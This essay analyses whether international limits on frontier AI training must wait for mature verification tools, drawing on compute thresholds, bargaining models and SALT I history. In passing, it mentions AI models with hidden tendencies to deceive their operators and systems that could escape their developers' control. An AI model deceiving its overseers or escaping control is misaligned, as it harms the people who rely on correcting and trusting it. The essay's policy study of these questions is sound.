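# Must binding limits on frontier AI wait for mature verification technology?

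## The two positions and the terms they use

Frontier AI usually means the most capable current general-purpose AI models and the work of building them. During 2026 a growing number of researchers and company heads have come to think that this work may have to slow down, and that no company or country will slow down for long while its rivals continue. An international limit is the obvious answer, but it raises an old arms control problem, because a state that keeps its promise wants to know whether the other side is doing the same. The means of checking this for AI are incomplete. A government considering a limit today can sign one it can only partly check, or it can wait, perhaps for years, until chips, computing records and inspections reliably expose cheating. While it waits, its own companies and its rival's will continue to build frontier models.

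### What a limit is and how a rival checks it

A binding limit is a state's commitment, in force and not merely declared, to keep AI development below a stated line. Many proposals define that line as a compute threshold. Compute means computing power, which developers count in FLOP, single arithmetic operations such as one multiplication. Developers produce a model through a training run, in which thousands of specialised chips work for weeks or months to adjust the model to large amounts of data. A compute threshold bars any run that uses more than a given number of operations. If the threshold is 10^26 FLOP and one chip performs 10^15 FLOP per second, a run at the threshold takes 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 1.16 million chip-days. That is 10,000 chips for about 116 days, or 1,000 chips for a little over three years. A violator could use fewer chips by running them for longer, but would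 need many chips or a long time.

That makes a compute threshold one of the easier limits to check. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's brief *Verification of Frontier AI* lists the amount and location of compute among the things outsiders can establish now or soon. Large-scale computing needs buildings and power, and one company, Taiwan's TSMC, makes roughly 90% of the most advanced AI chips. A rule against models with a hidden tendency to deceive their operators would be hard to check, because the techniques for reading a model's inner workings are too weak to settle the matter, often even for the developer. Some limits are also hard to check for political reasons. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report from Oxford, singles out detailed rules for mobile AI devices in weapons, which few armies would let a rival inspect.

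Monitoring means collecting information about what the other side is doing, and verification means using that information to judge whether the other side is keeping the agreement. States can do some monitoring without anyone's permission, using their own satellites, sensors and signals intelligence. They call these "national technical means", and the United States and the Soviet Union relied on them to check compliance with SALT I, their 1972 agreements on nuclear arms. Cooperative measures need the inspected state's consent. Researchers at Uppsala University (2026) describe an example under the 1987 INF Treaty, which banned a class of missiles. For thirteen years, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk and watched every truck that left, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah.

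AI has its own versions of these methods. Compute accounting checks records of the chips that factories made and sold against the chips that data centres declare, and looks for unexplained computation. A hardware-enabled mechanism is a function in or beside an AI chip that reports or restricts what the chip does. One of the UN board's examples is a power meter that detects tampering and reports how much energy a chip draws, though it cannot show what the chip was computing.

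Breakout time is how long a violator needs to turn cheating into an irreversible advantage, and it determines how good verification has to be. If a secret training run takes four months to produce such an advantage, detecting it within two months may be enough, but detecting it after six would be too late. Verification is adequate if it detects violations large enough to matter in time for a response, even if it misses small ones. An interim agreement is a short-term, partial agreement meant to hold while the parties negotiate a fuller one.

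### The case for waiting

The best-known statement of this case is Anthropic's June 2026 report *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark. It describes how the company's own models now write most of its code, and how AI systems might in time design their successors without human help, a process the report calls recursive self-improvement. Favaro and Clark would like the world to have the option of slowing or pausing, but they write that a meaningful pause requires several well-resourced developers in several countries to stop under the same conditions, and each to verify that the others have stopped. They regard even detectability, "a lower standard than verifiability", as much harder to reach for AI than for other technologies. Training runs are "far easier to conceal than missile silos", their inputs have many innocent uses, and a developer that secretly continues while the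 rest pause could take the lead. Favaro and Clark cite the INF Treaty as proof that verification regimes are possible, but add that such regimes took decades to build, which is more time than they think AI allows.

Anthropic promises little on this basis. It "expects" that it would slow down or pause if the verification systems existed and other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. It also wants agreement on what triggers a pause, what lifts it and who adjudicates, which better chips cannot provide. It asserts the comparison with missile silos without measuring how well a large training run can be hidden. It is also writing about developers checking on one another. Governments have satellites, intelligence services and customs records that companies lack, so the American government might be able to establish things about a Chinese laboratory that Anthropic could not.

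In *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, a commentary for the Council on Foreign Relations, Gordon Goldstein (2026) thinks Anthropic has understated the barriers to a pause. He counts four that the company acknowledges: time is short, earlier arms control is a poor fit, a pause must cover every actor in the race, and chip designers and manufacturers would have to take part. He considers a pause impossible to enforce without control of the chip supply chain, including physical verification devices. He adds that he expects China to stay out. He believes Beijing is determined to erase the American lead in compute and is interested in safeguards largely as a way to reduce the American advantage.

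Goldstein quotes a sentence from Anthropic to establish the chip barrier, but it comes from Anthropic's sketch of a future with fully self-improving AI and is not about pauses. He also presents the concentration of chip making as an obstacle, while the UN board sees it as a reason for hope, since a verification system would need the cooperation of only a few firms. He still wants a collective attempt, even against steep odds.

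On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a short statement called "Pacing the Frontier". *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, a post by the blogger thezvi, reprints the text and reports 1,224 signers, including Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki. Both companies endorsed it. The signers write that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down unilaterally. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this situation to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by defecting although both would prefer joint restraint. The signers add that the world lacks the tools to pace frontier AI development deliberately, and they ask the American government to support an international effort to build them. They name no threshold or date, and they do not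 ask anyone to slow down now.

Fortune (2026) called the letter's wording careful and slightly vague. thezvi thinks it was deliberately vague so that people who agree on preparing and on little else could sign, and the signers' comments support this. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing could do more harm than good and signed because he prefers a plan to a panic. Leo Gao of OpenAI, whose comment thezvi reproduces, says that "to survive we must coordinate to slow down". A thousand signatures are good evidence that people inside the companies are worried but poor evidence on whether limits must wait for verification tools, and writers on both sides of that question have claimed the letter as their starting point.

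*An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, summarises the technical argument for waiting, which it opposes. According to this argument, states will refuse any monitoring equipment that might leak trade secrets or other sensitive information, so the equipment must confirm that its owner is obeying the rule and reveal nothing else. Such devices are not yet robust. A government that controls the building can attack them, for instance by physically extracting their cryptographic keys or flipping bits with a laser, and so pass off a forbidden workload as a permitted one. The sceptics conclude that years of research are needed before anyone can sign an agreement. "Mature" verification in this argument must both expose cheating and protect secrets, and most of the difficulty comes from doing both at once. The UN board reports that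 expert estimates for hardware of this kind run from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility". If the pessimists are right, a government that waits for this hardware will never accept a limit.

### The case for starting now

People who would start now agree that rivals must check on each other, but they don't think the checking has to wait for new technology. Commentators in AI Frontiers propose what they call whole-lab inspection, in which American and Chinese inspectors would work inside the leading AI companies of both countries. This would end most of the companies' secrecy, but the commentators argue that the companies would lose little because their secrets already leak through staff turnover and espionage. Another plan is an interim agreement of a few months, which governments would check with satellites, spies, trade records and inspectors while they fund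 better tools. Advocates of both plans argue that if dangerous capabilities arrive quickly, governments without any agreement will fall back on emergency measures, whereas an early slowdown would give them years to improve the checking. The AI Frontiers commentators go further and claim that inspectors could "robustly" verify even a ban on AI systems that conduct AI research on their own. Their main evidence is that Americans and Russians once counted warheads on each other's bases. But to recognise forbidden research, inspectors would have to understand what the researchers are doing, not just count objects.

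### Three claims that people run together

People who say that limits must wait for verification may be predicting that states will not sign without it, advising states not to sign without it, or proposing that the first limits be ones that a rival can already check. A person can hold any of these views without the other two, and different evidence bears on each.

The prediction that states will not sign without strong verification is a claim about how governments behave, so past agreements can be evidence against it. Goldstein comes close to making this prediction, and the sceptics whom AI Frontiers answers do make it. The newsletter amodo, in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, says more hopefully that verification technology would let both countries pace AI development without naive trust. But several people who expect no agreement give reasons other than verification. Rob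 Enderle, an industry analyst whom SiliconANGLE (2026) interviewed, called a global pause practically impossible because the economic and security stakes are too high for any superpower to slow down. If he is right, even perfect verification would not bring about a pause. Part of Goldstein's view of China has the same implication, because a state trying to close a gap has reason to reject a limit that freezes it, however well both sides can verify compliance. Distrust of those calling for a pause matters too. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) points out that Anthropic had reportedly filed for a stock-market listing days before it issued its report.

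The advice that states should not sign depends on whether a government would lose more if the other side cheated or in an unrestrained race. Favaro and Clark give the central reason for it when they warn that a slowdown that lets the least cautious developers catch up could leave everyone less safe. Elsewhere Anthropic has argued that democracies must lead in AI and must not squander their advantage over China. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its chief executive, Amodei (2026), calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", a phrase that joins two of the claims, the prediction and the advice. He favours a slower pace, with coordination with China and continued export controls on chips. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he also insists no slowdown may allow Beijing to overtake the United States and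 its allies. Better verification would make that condition easier for Washington to meet but would give Beijing no new reason to accept it.

A more tentative version comes from Fist, Khan and colleagues at the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, they are unsure that pacing is worth its costs, and they reject any measure that systematically disadvantages more cautious countries, such as a limit that only one side obeys. They would fund verification technology now and decide later. Their full IFP report proposes using the American dialogue with China to prepare the measures. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong, of Tsinghua University in Beijing, also distrusts goodwill but sets a lower bar, asking for mechanisms that make deception harder and more costly. This standard is closer to adequate verification than to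 a demand that all cheating be detected.

People in both camps can adopt the design rule that the first limits should be ones a rival can already check. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a California research group, follows it in part. Because the parties do not trust one another, the draft sets training limits as FLOP thresholds, which inspectors can check by tracking chips. The UN board would likewise begin with large training runs and plain methods such as self-reporting and audit trails. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) starts domestically, with outside evaluators who have an employee's access to each company. He leaves coordination with authoritarian governments, and the problem of verifying their compliance, to a third step that he expects may be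 much harder.

A government that accepts the design rule has to decide whether any limit it can already check is worth having, not whether verification in general is mature. The draft superintelligence agreement would also restrict dangerous AI research, and "Pacing the Frontier" is most concerned about the automation of such research. Both are harder to detect by counting chips than a very large training run is.

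## What bargaining theory says about imperfect monitoring

Very large training runs are among the easiest AI activities to check, but a rival would still see only part of what the other side was doing. A limit on them could work anyway, because a state considering a secret run has to weigh the chance that its rival notices and how the rival would respond. Bargaining theory models states as comparing what they expect from keeping an agreement with what they expect from breaking it. This comparison can be used to work out how much monitoring is enough, but the answer depends on numbers that nobody has measured for AI.

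### When a partly checked limit deters cheating

Suppose a state has accepted a compute threshold and is considering a secret run above it. Let p be the chance that the other side detects the run before breakout, L the violator's loss if it does, and G the violator's gain if it does not. Cheating is a bad bet when

p × L > (1 − p) × G

The left side is the expected loss from cheating and the right side is the expected gain. The condition can be rearranged as G/L < p/(1 − p), so compliance depends on the chance of detection and the ratio of gain to loss. With a 50% chance of detection, a state will comply if the loss exceeds the gain. At 90%, it will comply unless the gain is at least nine times the loss.

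In an invented example, the violator needs twelve months to break out and the other side has a 5% chance of noticing in any one month. The violator goes unnoticed all year with probability 0.95^12, or 54%, so p is 46% and the limit deters only if G is below about 0.85 L. If the monthly chance is 15%, p rises to 86% and the limit deters as long as G is below about 6 L. If the breakout time is four months instead of twelve, p falls sharply.

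| Monthly chance of detection | Breakout time | p | Largest gain the limit can deter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 12 months | 46% | 0.85 L |
| 15% | 12 months | 86% | 6 L |
| 5% | 4 months | 19% | 0.23 L |
| 15% | 4 months | 48% | 0.92 L |

Several weak sources of information can add up to a fairly strong one. If satellites have a 30% chance of exposing a violation before breakout, informants 30% and customs records 20%, and each succeeds or fails independently, all three miss it with probability 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.8, or 39%. Together they give a p of 61%, and G may reach about one and a half times L. But the sources may not be independent. A violator who hides a forbidden run inside a declared data centre, under cover of commercial work, may evade both the satellites and the customs records. In the worst case, the other sources miss every violation that the satellites miss, and p stays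 at 30%.

### A permanent lead and an open race

This arithmetic favours waiting if a secret lead would be permanent, because G then has no upper limit and p has to approach certainty. If G is 100 times L, p must exceed 99%, which takes a 32% chance of detection every month for a year, or 68% every month for four months. Favaro and Clark's worry about a developer that secretly continues while the rest pause is strongest in this case. But a violator cannot be sure of gaining a permanent lead. If it thinks a secret run has a one in ten chance of producing one, and expects little otherwise, G falls to about 10 L and the required p to a still demanding 91%, or 18% a month over a year.

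A state that believes its lead is permanent also has a reason to refuse an agreement, even one it could verify perfectly. *Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026) makes this point about a deal in which Washington and Beijing would warn each other of large training runs. Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, thinks such a deal is plausible while neither side can be certain that a temporary lead would last. If a lead would be durable and decisive, the laggard would welcome the warning, but the leader would have no incentive to take part, even with better chips for verification.

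The other state's decision to sign needs its own calculation. Critics of partial verification tend to compare the limit with one that everybody keeps, but a state that refuses to sign gets open racing, in which its rival trains whatever it likes, at full scale and without the cost of hiding. Count open racing as zero. Let R be what the state gains if both sides keep the limit, D what it loses if the rival cheats undetected, and c the chance that the rival tries. If the state detects cheating in time, it goes back to racing and ends at about zero. Signing is then the better choice when

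(1 − c) × R > c × (1 − p) × D

Suppose, again for illustration, that D is five times R. Signing is then worthwhile if the chance of cheating is below 27% when p is 46%, or below 58% when p is 86%. If D is fifty times R and p is 46%, signing is worthwhile only if the chance of cheating is under 4%. So weak monitoring can be enough for a state that fears a modest setback, but it falls far short for one that fears a permanent defeat.

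The calculation overstates the value of the limit in one respect, because a state that restrains itself for eight months while its rival does not cannot rejoin the race where it left off. A leader loses more from this than a laggard. Even so, a state may reasonably sign an agreement that it cannot fully verify. A contributor to The Foreign Service Journal (2009) advised American officials to admit openly when effective verification is unattainable, and added that the United States could still pursue the agreement if it served the national interest.

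### What the violator loses

Fred Iklé, an American strategist who later headed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, thought that debates about detection neglected L. In *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, a RAND Corporation study, Iklé (1960) argued that the risk of detection will not deter a state unless it fears consequences that outweigh its gains. He developed the point in "After Detection—What?" (Foreign Affairs, January 1961), which Roberts (2001) quotes at length in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*. Iklé expected a violator to ask whether it could discourage, circumvent or absorb the other side's reaction. He thought it often could, because world opinion has a short memory and the injured government may not want to endanger other policies that seem more important than a violation that has already happened.

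Iklé distinguished two kinds of military response to cheating. "Restorative measures" bring back the situation that would have existed without the agreement. They deter poorly because a cheat that is caught ends up no worse off than if it had never signed, and a cheat that goes unnoticed ends up better off. Iklé summed this up as "heads you lose, tails we're even". In terms of the condition above, L is zero, so no p short of certainty will deter. With punitive measures, the injured state spends more on defence than it would have without the agreement and accepts the risk of a fiercer arms race, which Iklé called a "double sacrifice". If Washington discovered a secret Chinese training run, merely restarting its own large runs would be a restorative response. Daley suggests agreeing on penalties in advance, such as stricter inspections or the loss of market access.

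The record of enforcement partly supports Iklé's pessimism. A paper from the Deep Cuts Commission, a group that works on nuclear arms reductions, calls the response to violations probably the weakest part of verification regimes, and cites North Korea, Iraq and Iran. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank sceptical of arms control, says that Washington hesitates to act on cheating because it wants to protect the negotiating process. In an exchange published by the Carnegie Endowment (2010), two advocates of studying nuclear abolition ranked enforcement above verification, because even with perfect verification somebody would still have to deter and defeat a state that broke the ban.

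If these writers are right, a government that waits for better detection is waiting for p to rise while L stays small. Better tools might also raise L by providing more convincing evidence. Roberts recounts how many American allies came to doubt Washington's evidence after the Reagan administration failed to persuade them that the Soviet Union and its proxies were using chemical and biological weapons in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia. States that a violation does not threaten also have little desire to punish it. A tamper-proof record that both sides had agreed to trust would be harder to dismiss than an American intelligence claim, though states that did not want to act could still find reasons not to.

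### Access that reassures and exposes

Iklé's quip about heads and tails assumes that the violator got nothing from the agreement except a chance to cheat. A state that benefits from the agreement loses that benefit when the agreement collapses. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, build this into a formal model. One state can arm secretly, at a cost of k in each period, and each attempt succeeds with probability λ. The other state monitors it and detects a failed attempt with probability τ. Under a deal the first state refrains from arming, and the monitor offers it better terms in whatever they are disputing. With monitoring by national technical means alone, a deal is possible if and only if

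δ × [λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ −k + δ × λ × (W − V)

On the left, S is the surplus the deal creates by sparing both sides the costs of arming and conflict. The monitor can offer this surplus as a reward and withdraw it if it discovers a violation, either by detecting the effort to arm or by learning of the new weapon after the effort succeeds. The right side is the temptation to arm, where W is the value of being newly armed and V is what the state gets after detection and punishment. The factor δ, slightly below one, discounts the future.

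With invented values of 5 for S, 20 for W − V, 0.2 for k and close to one for δ, an attempt with a 10% chance of success per period requires a monitor that detects failed attempts at least 29% of the time. If the chance of success doubles to 20%, the requirement rises to 70%. Monitoring must therefore be much better in an AI race where secret work succeeds quickly than in a slow one. Coe and Vaynman show in an appendix that their main results also hold when both sides can arm.

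If satellites and spies cannot meet the requirement, the arming state can open itself to cooperative measures. Coe and Vaynman prove that if openness exposed nothing except compliance, some deal would always be possible without perfect monitoring, however strong the temptation to cheat. Their model also bears on Daley's leader who will not sign, because it lets a state with good prospects in an arms race obtain by negotiation what it would have won by racing, while both sides save the cost of the race. An AI laggard would therefore have to offer the leader enough to give up its advantage, and keep offering it for years. A leader that expects permanent dominance may doubt that any rival could do so.

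But openness exposes more than compliance. Inspectors who confirm that a base holds no forbidden weapons also learn how to attack it. Coe and Vaynman therefore add a second condition, an upper limit on openness beyond which the monitoring state would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the deal. If the least openness that reassures one side is more than the most that is safe for the other, there is no deal.

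They trace this trade-off through three periods. In the 1990s Iraq obstructed inspections, although investigators later established that it had suspended its forbidden weapons programmes by 1996. The office that had concealed those programmes also guarded Saddam Hussein, whom the United States was trying to overthrow, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Washington read the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons. Between the world wars the great powers limited capital ships, which spies could count in the shipyards, but not armies or air forces, where inspections would have revealed how depleted British stocks were. In the 1980s the United States proposed "anytime, anywhere" inspections for what became the INF Treaty, then found it could not accept them itself. The two sides settled for narrower access and a sensor that could recognise the banned missile without recording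 details of the others made at the same factory.

Both camps in the AI debate can cite the INF case. The inspections became acceptable only with new technology, but a fairly simple sensor for one factory was enough. Coe and Vaynman's wider claim needs more caution. The arms races they examine account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries, but how much of that spending the trade-off caused is much harder to establish.

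Coe and Vaynman leave false alarms out of their model, but note that these would make a deal harder to sustain because a compliant state might be punished anyway. In the simple example, suppose the monitor also has a 2% chance each month of wrongly accusing a compliant state, or 22% over a year. If a false accusation does as much harm to the state as a true one, the 5% monitor deters cheating only when G is below 0.45 L instead of 0.85 L. Adding sources raises p, but it also adds false alarms.

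### Technologies that hide in plain sight

The severity of the trade-off depends partly on the technology. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe examine how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses of 24 military technologies, and how widely armies and the civilian economy use each one. The first factor determines how closely a monitor has to look, and the second determines how much else it will see. Long-range missiles are distinctive and have few uses, so states have managed to limit them. Military and civilian uses of nuclear technology are harder to tell apart, but the technology is not widely used, and states have accepted intrusive inspections of it. Warships are easy to recognise but part of a large industry, so agreements on them rely on intelligence or restricted access.

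Drones, cyber weapons and space capabilities are widely used, and their military uses are hard to tell from their civilian ones. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination a "dead zone" and find that agreements failed to emerge on almost every technology in it. AI software seems to belong there, since the same model can write marketing copy, find flaws in computer code and analyse satellite images. Daley thinks large clusters of chips sit "uneasily" between the extremes. They are easy to spot, but one cluster may serve research, commercial products, intelligence agencies and the armed forces.

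A compute threshold avoids part of the problem because it covers every run above the line, civilian or military, so inspectors need not work out what a run is for. Coe and Vaynman mention that the interwar powers could similarly have banned all motor vehicles, including civilian ones, which would have made violations easier to spot but severely disrupted ordinary life. A compute threshold is much less drastic, but it also means giving up civilian benefits so that outsiders can check compliance. Vaynman and Volpe's findings do not rule out a bargain over a well-chosen part of AI, because they describe what states have managed so far with each kind of technology and hold other influences on arms control constant.

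### How much verification is enough

American officials have argued about p under other names for half a century. Allan Krass's 1985 study for SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, traces the standard of adequate verification to the Nixon, Ford and Carter administrations, which applied it to militarily significant Soviet cheating. Harold Brown, Carter's defence secretary, said the Soviet Union faced a "double bind" because cheating small enough to go undetected would not be worth the risk, and cheating large enough to matter would be detected.

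Brown's argument rested on the size of existing arsenals. When each side has thousands of warheads, a few hidden ones change little. One forbidden AI model may matter more, because a state that has trained it can make as many copies as its chips allow. Daley notes that if monitors discover the run only after training and copying, they learn of the violation but get no warning. The double bind would still work for AI if a run slightly over the threshold gave only a slightly better model, but not if it gave a much better one.

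The Reagan administration replaced "adequate" verification with "effective" verification and presented it as a stricter standard. *The Verification Issue*, a paper from the conservative Heritage Foundation, defended the change by arguing that the threat of detection had not stopped Soviet violations, many of which were militarily significant. The two standards differed less in definition than in rhetoric. One speaker in the later debate on the INF Treaty, whose remarks are among the papers in the CIA's *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence*, described effective verification as detecting militarily significant violations "in time to respond as necessary", words the Carter administration could also have used.

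Paul Nitze, Reagan's senior arms adviser, told a Senate committee that no regime could guarantee that the Soviet Union had not hidden some missiles. He said the treaty ensured that the Soviets could keep a militarily significant secret force "only at great cost and risk" (Belcher 1988, *INF Treaty Safeguards Unprecedented*). The cost of hiding missiles reduces G, and the risk is p × L. William Colby, a former CIA director, similarly told the committee that the Soviets could hide single weapons but not "an effective military force" (Los Angeles Times 1988).

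Some critics want more than any monitor can deliver. SIPRI describes a school of thought that sees the real danger in whatever the monitor has not found, and quotes its "theorem", "We have never found anything that the Soviets have successfully hidden". The sentence is true by definition, so no evidence could satisfy people who reason from it. When Brown was defending SALT II, the 1979 successor to SALT I, a senator asked him whether his wife would be content to hear that he had been "adequately faithful". Krass objected that the question confuses a standard of behaviour with a standard for monitoring it. An adviser who says that limits on AI must wait for mature verification should say what would count as mature. If it means proof that no hidden training run exists anywhere, the limits will never be adopted, because no monitor can supply that proof.

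Nancy Gallagher, a scholar of nuclear verification, argues that officials choose the verification standard politically. On Daley's account of her work, instruments' detection limits and measurable false-alarm rates narrow the range of reasonable answers, but politicians decide how much of the remaining risk to accept. For example, a state could in principle muffle a nuclear test by setting it off in a large underground cavity. Opponents of a test ban made this evasion sound easy and supporters stressed how hard it would be to carry out, but neither side's preferred standard followed from the science. The same was true of the 1963 dispute over whether three or seven inspections a year were enough.

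Coe and Vaynman reply that domestic politics causes trouble only because the trade-off between transparency and security is usually severe. If inspections exposed no secrets, a government could accept enough of them to satisfy even the other side's hawks. Such inspections would probably satisfy hawks who want a low chance of undetected cheating, but they cannot satisfy people who treat every gap in the evidence as a sign of concealment. The US Senate's two-thirds requirement gives such people considerable power over treaties.

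### Whether better monitoring makes agreement easier

Daley combines the trade-off with Gallagher's argument and concludes that a technically stronger monitor can narrow the space for agreement, which is a problem for those who would wait. Suppose a state lets its rival receive bare reports of how its data centres use their chips. By combining them with satellite images, job advertisements and electricity data, the rival may learn when a laboratory is preparing a new model or how much computing the state could mobilise in a crisis. As AI analysis improves, the rival may be able to infer more from the same stored reports, so the inspected state restricts what it hands over. This leaves more doubt about compliance, which domestic opponents of the agreement use to demand a higher standard. Meeting that standard requires more access, which increases the fear of spying again.

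Coe and Vaynman's model helps show when this would happen. Better satellites or spies raise τ without new access, which makes agreement easier. Coe and Vaynman credit spy satellites with much of the progress in Cold War arms control. Analysis that draws more secrets out of the same access lowers the upper limit on openness, which makes agreement harder. A device that confirms compliance and conceals everything else, as the INF sensor did on a small scale, relaxes the second condition. So only some improvements in monitoring risk causing Daley's loop. Daley argues for the loop by analogy with nuclear history and gives no case in which better monitoring of computing made a negotiation fail.

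He does propose ways to slow the loop. He says designers should build systems that let the inspected state check what each channel collected and kept, a property he calls "filterability", and independent teams should test how much each system leaks before governments fix their positions. Researchers have measured and reduced leakage in six narrow verification tasks, but he says it is conjecture whether such protection would hold against a state. He wants the testing to start in short cycles, because the scientists who prepared the nuclear test ban's monitoring system took two decades.

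### What the models leave open

The inequalities identify the quantities that matter, but governments have to estimate the violator's own beliefs about them. In 1976 American officials judged the treaty banning biological weapons worth having although they could hardly verify it, partly because they thought such weapons were of doubtful use. SIPRI quotes their reasoning, which implies that G was small. Moscow evidently disagreed. Roberts refers to later revelations of illicit biological weapons work in the former Soviet Union. American estimates of what a secret AI programme is worth to Beijing could also be wrong, either too high or too low.

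The formal model also makes assumptions that fit missiles better than software. Coe and Vaynman assume that a state which succeeds in arming reveals it at once, because it wants to bargain from strength. A government with a secret AI lead might prefer to keep it hidden and use it. If success no longer led to discovery, the monitoring requirement in the invented example would rise from 29% to 40% for the slower violator and from 70% to 95% for the faster one. The model also has only two players, each a unified actor, whereas an AI agreement would have to bind companies with interests of their own and countries that host chips for others. Finally, the model treats detection rates as fixed, but more efficient training methods would let a violator do more with fewer chips each year.

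The bargaining model's costs of failure are those of arming and war. People who fear that a rushed system could escape its developers' control would add that danger to the cost of racing, which increases the surplus from a deal. They would also reduce G, since a secret run might harm the state that conducts it. A government that discounts the danger would put a much lower figure for it into the same inequality and might reasonably refuse to sign.

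## SALT I: limits checked by satellite

In May 1972, after two and a half years of Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed two agreements that bound the United States and the Soviet Union to limits on nuclear weapons without inspections. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited defences against incoming missiles, and the Interim Agreement froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles. Both relied on national technical means, which in practice meant reconnaissance satellites. The two rivals thus signed with partial monitoring, although American satellites had by then been photographing Soviet missile bases for almost twelve years.

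### The terms

The Interim Agreement barred both countries from starting new fixed launchers for intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) after 1 July 1972, though they could finish those already under construction. According to NTI's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks Treaty (SALT I)*, a summary by an American non-profit that works on nuclear risks, the United States could have up to 710 missile tubes on 44 modern submarines, and the Soviet Union up to 950 on 62. Each tube above their starting levels of 656 and 740 had to replace an older launcher on land or at sea, so reaching the ceilings meant giving up 54 old launchers for the United States and 210 for the Soviet Union. Both countries could replace old missiles with new ones, provided they enlarged their silos, the underground shafts that hold the missiles, by no more than 10 to 15 percent.

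The freeze left the Soviet Union with more launchers. Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I*, which reproduces a State Department history, puts the American force at 1,054 ICBMs, unchanged since 1967. The Soviet force had grown from around 1,000 to around 1,500 during the talks. American negotiators accepted the difference because the United States led in technology and in long-range bombers. Congress was less comfortable with it and passed a resolution urging the president not to accept inferior levels in a future treaty.

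The ABM Treaty allowed each country two defended sites, one around its capital and one around a field of ICBM silos. Article III permitted up to 100 launchers and 100 interceptor missiles at each site, and a 1974 protocol cut the number of sites to one per country. The treaty also banned interceptors based in space. Because missile defences depend on large radars, it allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of each country's territory, facing outward.

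In Article XII of the ABM Treaty, the parties agreed to check each other's compliance by national technical means, used "in a manner consistent with generally recognized principles of international law". They promised not to interfere with each other's means or use deliberate concealment to impede the checking, though the ban on concealment exempted existing practices in construction, assembly, conversion and overhaul. Article V of the Interim Agreement uses almost the same words. The ABM Treaty also set up the Standing Consultative Commission, where American and Soviet officials could raise questions about compliance in private. The commission had no power to punish a breach.

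The Interim Agreement had a term of five years, during which the parties had to keep negotiating a fuller one, and either could leave with six months' notice. The United States warned that it might withdraw from the ABM Treaty, which had no end date, if the two sides did not reach the fuller agreement within five years. They did not, but in September 1977 each government announced that it would keep observing the Interim Agreement's limits while the talks continued.

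### How Washington gave up inspectors

From 1946 to 1970 the official American position was that arms control needed some form of on-site inspection. Moscow usually replied that inspection was a pretext for espionage. Two 1977 papers by Robert Perry, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, trace how the American position changed. *Breakout Warning* was a top-secret study for the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, and *The Faces of Verification* was an address to a conference near London. The government released both in 2025. Perry warned that the study had not gone through RAND's usual peer review, and the released copy lacks some pages.

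In 1965 the arms control agency argued that satellites could adequately verify limits on the number and kinds of missile launchers. By 1967 President Johnson had accepted this as a basis for informal talks with Moscow, but the CIA and the Joint Chiefs of Staff had not. In 1968 the Joint Chiefs objected that nobody could show satellites would find violations early enough for an effective response, that treaty work would take resources from assessing other threats, and that an accusation based only on satellite photographs would expose the whole collection system. The first objection is close to what critics of early AI limits say today.

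In August 1968 the National Security Council nevertheless agreed to rely on satellites. It told negotiators to seek inspections wherever photographs left doubt, but in 1970 Moscow rejected all inspections and would discuss only a clause that let one side ask to visit a suspect site and the other refuse. Washington had already decided privately that it could do without inspectors.

That decision followed rapid improvements in satellite cameras. Perry reports that the first CORONA satellites, which dropped their film back to Earth in capsules, could distinguish objects about eight metres across. Even so, two flights in 1960 were enough to show that Soviet claims of missile superiority were false. By 1970 American satellites could routinely distinguish objects of about 45 centimetres. The Space Review's *Arms control and satellites*, a history based on declassified files, quotes a 1968 intelligence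 report stating that no new ICBM complexes had appeared in the Soviet Union during the past year. Analysts could be that definite because they believed CORONA would have photographed any new complexes.

The Space Review finds surprisingly little early scepticism about verification by satellite. The Joint Chiefs were an exception, as was the National Reconnaissance Office (NRO), the secret agency that ran the satellites. NRO officers followed the talks closely and complained that other agencies were speaking for them and promising too much. One wrote of having to "temper the optimism" of everyone involved about what NRO systems could do.

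Some of that optimism concerned HEXAGON, a satellite that had not yet flown. It would photograph large areas, as CORONA did, but in much finer detail. The Nixon administration cancelled it in the spring of 1969 to save money, then reversed the decision after CIA officials prepared papers showing that the American SALT proposals all assumed HEXAGON's photographs would be available. HEXAGON first flew in June 1971, eleven months before the signing. So when the talks opened, the United States had been using satellite photography for nine years, but a crucial improvement was still in development.

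### Limits that a camera could check

The negotiators limited things that stood outdoors and took years to build. Silos require extensive digging, shipyards build submarines in the open, and an ABM site needs large radars. Perry estimated that developing and deploying a new ICBM took four to eight years, so a satellite that missed the first months of work would have many more chances to detect it.

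William Harris, another RAND researcher, saw a danger in this approach. In *Breakout Part I*, a draft for the same agency, he wrote that negotiators are tempted to limit what they can verify even when other things matter more to strategic stability. He quoted the agency's example: a limit on the number of ABM sites is easier to check than a ban on improving air defences until they can stop missiles. He thought that, as weapons changed, the things the treaties barred each side from concealing were a shrinking share of what mattered.

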